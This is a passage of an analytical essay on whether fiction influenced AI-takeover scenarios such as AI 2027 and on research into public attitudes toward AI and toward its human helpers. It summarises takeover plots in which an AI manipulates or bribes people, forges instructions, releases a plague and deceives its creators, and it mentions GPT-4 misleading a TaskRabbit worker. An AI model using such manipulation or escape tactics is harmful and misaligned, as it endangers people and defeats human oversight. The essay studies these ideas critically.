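*A Friendly Face* also resembles AI 2027, which came out two years later. In both, safety researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs, a rival is close behind, managers push ahead and someone from the company warns the press. Kokotajlo knew the story, because the team extended one scene after he commented on it. But he had been writing scenarios since 2021 and had already influenced von Wendt, so the resemblance doesn't show which of them had the ideas first. Anyone who followed news about AI companies might also have thought of a safety team losing an argument with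 management.

The team's earlier story, *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (2023), has human helpers who would fit into a thriller. Runaway programs beg computer users for protection or promise them great wealth, and some users let the programs onto their machines. Other programs bribe and threaten the people who run servers. Von Wendt wrote in the comments that the team chose the plot because few people had described it in detail and they wanted to show that open-source AI could be dangerous too. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, asked them to label it as fiction from the start.

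Films helped inspire the camp project, but mainly by showing that stories can persuade. The team had heard that *WarGames* and *The Day After* changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war. This explains why the team wrote stories but doesn't account for their content.

### Where other scenario writers got their ideas

Kokotajlo describes a method that doesn't rely on novels. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he wrote his 2021 scenario by starting from existing technology and repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. He reasoned that once a model predicted text well, people would train it to chat, then to write notes to itself, then to work in teams. One of his mistakes also fits this account. He expected developers to train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, because game-playing AI had been a major line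 of research in the 2010s, but they used coding, math and web research problems instead.

Storytelling had a clearer part in *AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50) that the team wanted to work through what a takeover would look like because hardly anyone had done so. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had already written a novel, *Unsong*, then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. A joke in the introduction credits Alexander with "the fun parts" and the rest of the team with the boring ones. Alexander shaped the prose, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked out the plot.

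Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as a story because he thinks people do not believe something can happen until they can picture it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, he calls it food for the imagination. The AI in the story picks out criminal groups and cult leaders it can easily manipulate, protects them from a plague it is about to release, and then offers to save them if they work in its secret bases. They are constantly watched through cameras and microphones, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears. This is closer to a thriller than anything in AI 2027, but Clymer could have learned from sources other than thrillers that desperate people will join whoever has the medicine.

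Among the scenario writers, Yudkowsky has the strongest personal connection to science fiction. He credits a Vernor Vinge collection he read at sixteen with setting him on his life's work. In its title story, *True Names* (1981), a mysterious figure called the Mailman recruits hackers online and turns out to be a forgotten government security program. Yudkowsky therefore knew a story about an AI with human helpers long before he imagined an AI paying a stranger to mix the contents of some packages. However, he credits Vinge's comment in an author's note, that nobody can predict a world with minds greater than ours, rather than the plot. That influence better explains why he thinks about superhuman AI than why he imagined it using a human helper.

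Yudkowsky's own fiction has since had a similar effect. Neel Nanda and Alex Turner are among the AI safety researchers who say his long Harry Potter story helped draw them into the field, though a novel can change someone's career without supplying any of the ideas in their later work.

### The same facts, used twice

Scenario writers can also draw on many real examples. In an early online debate, a skeptic asked how an AI inside a computer could make use of the things it ordered. Someone replied that it could use people, since programs already directed the movements of some warehouse workers, criminals made money anonymously online, and intelligence agencies regularly paid, blackmailed and deceived people. The reply mentioned no fiction, but its examples cover most of the helpers in the expert scenarios. Clymer compares his AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who turned native peoples against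 each other before conquering them.

The novelists and screenwriters used much of the same material. Suarez knew company databases from his own work, and the crime app in *Westworld* parodies the gig economy. In *A.I. Books*, Hertling admits to being biased but calls *Avogadro Corp* "a very realistic AI emergence scenario". A novelist and a forecaster who both study fraud and ask how an AI could use it will probably both think of forged e-mails, even if neither has read the other.

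The third premise therefore needs a feature that two people would be unlikely to invent independently. Mapmakers, for example, sometimes add a nonexistent street to help them recognize copies. If the same imaginary street appears on two maps, one mapmaker almost certainly copied the other, whereas a river on both maps would not be proof of copying.

A stranger paid to help the AI is weak evidence that a scenario borrowed from fiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of writers who borrowed would include one, and so would 80 percent of those who did not. Finding one would then raise the probability of borrowing from 30 percent to less than 33 percent. The levels and ranks in *Daemon* would be much stronger evidence. If 10 percent of borrowers would include them but only one in a thousand other writers, finding them would raise the probability from 30 percent to about 98 percent.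 The expert scenarios contain payment, blackmail and flattery, but they do not give recruits levels or magic rings.

The dates also make some links doubtful. Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of his chapter in 2006, the year Suarez self-published *Daemon*, so that novel is an unlikely source. The AI-box games came before both *Avogadro Corp* and *Ex Machina*, so they can't have drawn on either. *Neuromancer* and *Colossus* are old enough to have influenced everyone, but because almost everyone in the field could have known them, it is hard to guess what any of these writers would have imagined without them.

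### Readers who build things, and a researcher who advised a film

Suarez has had more visible influence on people who build technology than on people who write scenarios. He has spoken at the headquarters of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In their description of the podcast episode *Daemon, DAO's and Cislunar Exploration with Daniel Suarez*, Herndon and Dryhurst say that his two Daemon novels inspired aspects of the formation of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs no single person controls.

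People use Ethereum to set up decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose rules and money are partly controlled by such programs. This resembles the way the Daemon pays people for completing tasks. But what the hosts of a friendly interview say is weaker evidence of influence than a founder's own account would be. Even a founder who loved the novels might have been thinking of their self-governing towns rather than a program that hires killers.

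If the hosts are right, fiction may have affected scenarios indirectly. RentAHuman pays its workers in cryptocurrency, so a forecaster who imagines an AI doing the same is describing a payment system that already exists. The novels could have helped inspire part of that technology even if the forecaster never read them.

A researcher influenced *Ex Machina*. Alex Garland read Murray Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), a book about consciousness and the brain, while working on the script, and then asked him to advise on the film. The film alludes to the book in the code that Caleb types on screen, which prints its ISBN when run. So when a scenario about a manipulative AI resembles *Ex Machina*, part of the reason may be that the filmmakers had listened to people who study AI.

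| Link | Evidence | What one probably took from the other | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Das System* to *A Friendly Face* | The same man worked on both | Skill in telling stories | Strong for style, weak for content |
| Scott Alexander's writing to AI 2027 | The authors' own credits | An engaging style | Strong for style only |
| Vinge to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's own account | An interest in superhuman minds | Strong for his career, weak for the hired stranger |
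| *Daemon* to Ethereum | A podcast description | Perhaps organizations that run on code | Weak, and about builders |
| Kokotajlo to von Wendt | Von Wendt's own account | A changed view of AI | Strong, from scenarios to fiction |
| Shanahan to *Ex Machina* | His book, his advice and the hidden ISBN | Ideas about consciousness | Strong, from research to fiction |

### Whether a story can be evidence

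A scenario writer who borrowed from a novel could still be right, because an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. But it would be a mistake to treat the novel as evidence. Yudkowsky warned against this in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complaining that when he brought up advanced AI, people started discussing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were historical cases.

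His main objection is that a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster should spread probability over many. Even people who know a film is invented may start from its picture of the future and adjust it too little. He thought the greatest harm was that other people's stories stop us from using our own imaginations.

Nick Bostrom had made a related point in 2002, when he warned of a "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from entertainment, so they may overestimate how likely a future is if it makes a good plot. Films seldom show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes. So two of the writers most likely to be accused of borrowing from science fiction had warned against doing so years before their best-known books on AI. Science fiction may still have influenced them, since people can be wrong about where their ideas come from.

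The reply is that stories can widen the range of possibilities people consider, even if they don't show how likely each one is. The research group AI Impacts gives this as one reason for its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which collects short, concrete accounts of how AI might develop. It hopes that filling out the range of plausible futures will reduce bias. For the group's *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo and Katja Grace told participants that their stories needed no literary merit and that they could just criticize other people's stories if they preferred. The group also recommends published fiction, which it rates in *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* by a rough mix of realism, useful intuitions and ease of reading.

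These two positions are compatible. A security officer who reads *Daemon* might reasonably ask whether a hostile service could recruit people through a game. The arrests in Kharkiv, unlike the novel, are some evidence that it could. Yudkowsky's complaint applies only if the officer doesn't look for such real-world evidence. His worry about anchoring also applies less to someone who reads thirty different stories than to someone who has seen one famous film.

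Writing a story can also expose a weak assumption. Kokotajlo says that working through every step sometimes makes a possibility look more plausible to him, and sometimes reveals plot holes he cannot fix. Lifland says the team spent some time trying to write an ending in which humanity succeeded even though it needed much more than two or three months to make its AI safe, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The attempt taught them something about their own beliefs, but other writers might have found realistic assumptions.

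Details are also hard to get right. Lifland puts the chance that an AI would have the particular goals in AI 2027 at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but the team had to choose something. He also points out that a writer who always picks the likeliest event will end up with a future that is too normal. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, leaving it out is the best guess for each month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67 percent. A realistic scenario therefore needs some unlikely events, and remembered fiction is a convenient place to find them. If novels have influenced the contents of scenarios without their writers noticing, they may well have done so through the choice of such details.

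### Whether the form favors traitors

Avin observes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that fictional narratives have long dominated thinking about AI's future, and that one of their problems is the need to entertain. Traitors are entertaining because they have motives and secrets and might get caught. A forecaster who writes a story might therefore overstate the role of human betrayal.

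AI 2027 is weak evidence for this suspicion. The essay *AI 2027 as sci fi* compares it to the earlier science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon's future histories, which cover enormous spans of time with very few characters. AI 2027's only named actors are countries, companies and AIs. The essay does find an old plot in it, in which a treacherous adviser flatters a king and then stabs him in the back, but the adviser is the AI and the king is humanity. The humans trust the AI too much, but none of them betrays other humans to it, as Cypher does in *The Matrix*.

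Clymer's criminals and cult leaders are more colorful, but they are unnamed groups who appear late in his story, after the AI has started a war and a plague. They also have a strong excuse, since the AI controls the vaccines. He gives more attention to the company's researchers, who are excited, frightened and mostly confused.

Some recent critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that scenarios leave people out. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two accounts in which humans gradually lose control. He objects that society in these accounts slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict. He wants scenario writers to allow for protest movements, attachment to AI, and people who resist because they feel pushed. His criticism would also apply to a sudden takeover story in which millions of people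 watch robots fill the country and hardly anyone objects. More realistic scenarios would probably contain more collaborators and more people trying to stop them.

In Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted*, one discussion participant criticizes AI 2027 as a "very neat narrative" that gives most readers little they can use. The participants also agree that a prediction can itself affect the future. A scenario about hired helpers might cause harm by giving a criminal an idea, or prevent it by making a worker ask who posted the job.

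The story form may favor a decisive moment more than it favors a traitor. AI 2027 splits into two endings at a committee's 6–4 vote. Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly to show what success might look like, and partly to avoid suggesting that it was certain of disaster. Those are good reasons, but the split makes it look as though six people at one meeting were responsible for what followed. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano sets out to replace "the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a malicious machine surprises its creators. In one part of his alternative, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and slowly loses sight of what it wants, so there may be no meeting at which anyone could have voted to stop.

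In *A Friendly Face*, a team led by a thriller writer invented a collaborator who would fit that slower kind of failure. The company's chief financial officer admits that the AI writes all her e-mails and that she reads them each morning and tells it to send them, sometimes without knowing who they're going to. She isn't greedy, frightened or in love, and she eventually resigns because she wants a job where she can decide something.

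## Whether fiction shaped public intuitions about complicity

Few people would think of that chief financial officer as a collaborator, because she is nothing like Cypher. Films and novels may have taught them what a machine's helper looks like, but it is easy to confuse this idea with the more familiar one that science fiction makes people afraid of AI. There are three separate claims:

- Fiction affects attitudes to AI, such as how much people fear it or want to ban it.
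- Fiction affects beliefs about whether people would help a rogue AI.
- Fiction affects how much people blame the helpers.

Researchers have often tested the claim about attitudes, with mostly weak results. None of the studies discussed here links fiction to expectations about helpers or to blame for them. Other studies may, but on this evidence both claims are guesses.

### Science fiction and fear of AI

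Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, sort stories about AI into four hopes, such as living forever, and four matching fears, such as an uprising. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about all eight. Of those who answered, 44 percent had come across the idea that computers might become more powerful than us. The prospect concerned 45 percent and excited 7 percent, and nearly twice as many thought it likely as unlikely.

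These figures show that the idea is familiar, but people could have learned it from the news or conversation rather than from fiction. When 622 people described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues think 14 is too few to support a conclusion.

None of the eight stories includes a human helper. The survey question closest to complicity was whether people can influence how AI develops, and about 62 percent of respondents said they could not. One explained that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks." Each crewman who bombed Dresden could have said much the same about his air force. But the survey had no question about whether someone who makes no difference is to blame for joining in.

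In an experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and the science fiction they had seen. Half answered the questions about films and series first, so that those stories would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. They report in Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

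People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The order of the questions was random, so this is some evidence that thinking about films changes what fans say. The evidence is limited because it comes from a small part of the sample, and because the study reminded people of films like *The Terminator* rather than showing them. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but do not quantify it in their summary.

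For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, measuring support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. People who watched science fiction nearly every day became only about 0.06 points more favorable than people who seldom watched it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same comparison for technology news showed a statistically significant difference of 0.30 points.

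This average combines two opposite patterns. Support rose with science fiction viewing among people who followed technology news, and fell with it among people who often talked about technology. By the study's estimates, each step up in viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, predicts a rise of 0.20 points for someone who follows the news nearly every day but seldom talks about technology, and a fall of 0.25 for someone who does the reverse. But such combinations explain less than 1 percent of the variation in attitudes.

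Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About one in nine mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and those who did were no more hostile to AI than anyone else. But an earlier experiment that the article describes found that film images can reinforce a written message. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing machines such as Skynet with a text about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with a text about progress.

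The Royal Society is more confident that stories have influence. Its report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* says that exaggerated hopes and fears can affect public confidence in AI. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, who could explain how this might happen but did not measure it. A recent review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

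### Why a correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation between watching science fiction and fearing AI would not show that the films caused the fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that films have no effect and that 500 people in a town of 1,000 already worry about AI. If 60 percent of the worriers watch robot films but only 30 percent of the others do, a survey would find that 67 percent of viewers worry about AI, compared with 36 percent of everyone else.

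Other differences between people can also mislead. Women in Brewer and colleagues' survey were less favorable to AI than men, so if women also watched less science fiction, a simple comparison would make watching it appear to improve opinions of AI. Brewer and colleagues adjust for gender, age, education and many other factors, and they compare people who began with similar attitudes. This rules out many false explanations, but not those based on differences the survey didn't measure.

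Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who watches what. But nearly everyone in the comparison group will already know about killer robots, so such an experiment can only measure the effect of one more film.

### What people can picture and what they expect

Films may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT appeared. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

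Most students described the bad future vividly, often with the help of a film, but had trouble describing the good one in detail. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them still mentioned it.

Few of the students expected the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated but partly true, and they tended to place the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. The later group also relied more on their own experience of AI, so films may be losing some of their influence.

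Interviews with 60 students can't show how they would have pictured the future without these films. Still, none of the answers that Vicsek and Pinter quote includes a person who takes the robots' side. One student imagines "humans against robots", with people fleeing through a burning landscape.

### Taking advice from an AI and delegating to one

Other experiments show how people behave when an AI is involved in wrongdoing, though they don't involve fiction. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Most first read a short piece of advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an early language model.

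Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. AI advice had about the same effect as human advice, and telling people the source made no difference. Lanz and colleagues, by contrast, found that people resisted unethical instructions more when they came from an AI supervisor. One possible reason for the difference is that people are free to ignore advice, so those who follow it may already want to cheat and be looking for a justification.

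Leib and colleagues studied how people behave and did not ask anyone to judge those who cheated. They cite earlier research in which people shared responsibility for harmful outcomes with AI systems, much as they do with other people. A courier might therefore feel less guilty if an AI had suggested the delivery, but a jury might not accept that as an excuse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, also used a die game, but here people gave instructions to a machine. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. The figure fell when a machine reported for them, and it depended on how they instructed it:

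| How people instructed the machine | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial probably makes cheating easier because people can get the result they want without asking for a lie. They are delegating rather than obeying, since they want the dishonest result themselves and let a machine produce it instead of carrying out what another party wants. This makes them closer to principals than to accomplices.

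Both roles appear in *Avogadro Corp*. David Ryan delegates when he tells ELOPe to protect his project and leaves the method to the program, while his colleagues obey when they move the servers. The 15 percent figure makes Ryan's behavior more believable, but it isn't evidence about his colleagues' behavior. The officials in AI 2027 also resemble delegators, since they accept good results from Agent-5 without understanding how it gets them.

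Part of the research does concern obedience, but to other people. In these experiments, most people did not fully obey blatantly dishonest instructions, even though they could earn a bonus for obeying. GPT-4 was much more compliant, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, obeying 93 percent of the time in the die game and 61 percent of the time in a game about taxes. The language models tested are now old.

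The refusals offer some hope that people would turn down a rogue AI. But one of the instructions was "please cheat for the maximum", and a rogue AI trying to get a modem delivered would have no reason to be so blunt. Köbis and colleagues also did not ask people how many others they expected to obey, so these experiments cannot show whether people expect far too many traitors or far too few.

### The Entity's followers and the President's film

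In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), Gabriel trusts the Entity's predictions and kills for it. The assassin Paris works for him until the Entity predicts she will betray him, and he stabs her. By the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), Gabriel has lost the Entity's favor and wants to control it.

The Entity also has a cult in the sequel, whose members want the AI to destroy civilization so that the survivors can start again. Some of them work in armies and governments. One attacks the hero, Ethan Hunt, aboard an American submarine, and another tries to shoot the President. They know what they serve and want it to win, so they are as blameworthy as Greer in *Person of Interest*.

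The 2023 film also shows people who help the Entity without knowing it. In the opening scene, the Entity makes a nonexistent enemy appear on a Russian submarine's sonar. The crew fire a torpedo, which turns around and sinks them. Later the Entity imitates a teammate's voice and sends Hunt the wrong way through Venice while Gabriel kills Hunt's friend Ilsa Faust. Like Avogadro's employees, Hunt trusts forged instructions, and he has even less time to check them.

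President Joe Biden watched this film at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. A second Fortune article (2023), published two days after the first, said the film had "helped inspire" the order.

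Reed's remark doesn't support that claim, because it suggests that Biden was already worried. There is plenty of evidence that he was. The Independent reported that in the months before the order he discussed AI twice with his science advisers, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology leaders about it. The White House also announced that it was drafting an order on July 21, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas.

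The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but nothing in these reports shows that the order would have been different without it, or suggests that he learned anything from it about human helpers. Reed was talking about what could go wrong with AI in general.

### The Cypher hypothesis

Memorable villains such as Cypher may lead people to expect conscious traitors and overlook unwitting helpers. None of the studies above tests this hypothesis, but it is plausible because people tend to think something is common if they can easily recall an example. Cypher's steak dinner with Agent Smith is much easier to remember than an office worker reassigning servers.

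There is a little indirect evidence that fiction shaped public intuitions about complicity. Vicsek and Pinter think films supply plots and character roles that people use even when they don't believe the story. If those roles include the traitor but not the unwitting courier, people may find the courier harder to imagine. For example, in their reports about Biden, Fortune and The Independent both say that the Entity sinks a submarine, but leave out the sailors who fire the torpedo. This is weak evidence, though, because a one-sentence summary has to leave out most details.

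The most serious difficulty is that people may not think of human helpers at all. The fictional examples most often mentioned in Brewer and colleagues' survey were the Terminator films, *I, Robot*, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and none of these is famous for a human who helps a machine against other people. The survey asked about AI, not its helpers, so it could easily have missed Cypher from *The Matrix*. But if its answers are typical, fiction may teach people to expect all humans to be on the same side in a war with AI.

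Popular films also contain memorable unwitting helpers. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the engineer Miles Dyson does the work that will lead to Skynet without knowing it. He is horrified when he finds out, and he dies destroying his work. He gives viewers who remember him an example of a decent man who nearly helps end the world by doing his job.

People might overlook unwitting helpers even if they had never seen a film. A courier carrying a modem for an AI looks like any other courier, while a man who shoots his crewmates, as Cypher does in *The Matrix*, is easy to notice. The Arup employee followed forged instructions for a week before he found out, and his colleagues' failure to see him as a threat can be explained without fiction.

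If the hypothesis is true, it could matter most to people who guard against AI takeovers. A company that expects a Cypher might screen its staff for resentment and greed, and still let a loyal employee act on a forged e-mail. The implications for blame are less clear. People who expect traitors might assume that the courier knew, or they might excuse him too readily because he is so unlike Cypher, even after he ignored plain warning signs.

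Fiction could also make people careless. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like the plot of a film. The TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot was half joking, and perhaps the idea would have seemed less funny if films had not made it so familiar. That familiarity would help explain why someone ignored a warning sign, but it would be a poor excuse if the sign was obvious.

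### An experiment that could test it

A good experiment would show people different stories and then ask them about the same helpers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is a useful model. Its participants answer questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Most packets differ only in the kind of AI they describe and whether they describe it in human terms, but one group reads alarming articles about large-scale dangers from AI. If even those articles changed nobody's views, the experiment would probably be too insensitive to detect the effect of a few differences in wording.

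An experiment on complicity could assign people at random to one of five groups:

| What the group sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Cypher's bargain and betrayal | To test the effect of a conscious traitor |
| Office workers who obey an AI's forged e-mails | To test the effect of unwitting helpers |
| A human spy who betrays friends to a human enemy | To check whether any story about treason has the same effect |
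| A story with no AI and no betrayal | To provide a comparison |
| A factual report about people who did jobs for an AI without knowing it | To check that the questions can detect a change |

Afterward, participants would imagine that 100 people had helped an AI escape and estimate how many of them knew what they were doing. If the Cypher hypothesis is right, people who had just watched Cypher would give a higher estimate than the comparison group. Participants would also rate, from 0 to 100, how much they blamed each of four couriers who delivered the modem. One had no reason to ask questions, one ignored warning signs, one knew everything and acted freely, and one knew everything but had a child held hostage.

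The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group, or almost 2,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in blame between two groups, if ratings typically varied by about 25 points from person to person. The researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that fades quickly could hardly shape public opinion.

Even a careful experiment would leave some doubt, because participants would already have absorbed decades of films, jokes and secondhand plots, and some would know Cypher's story. If the clip made no difference, that could mean either that fiction has little influence on these judgments or that earlier fiction had already shaped them.
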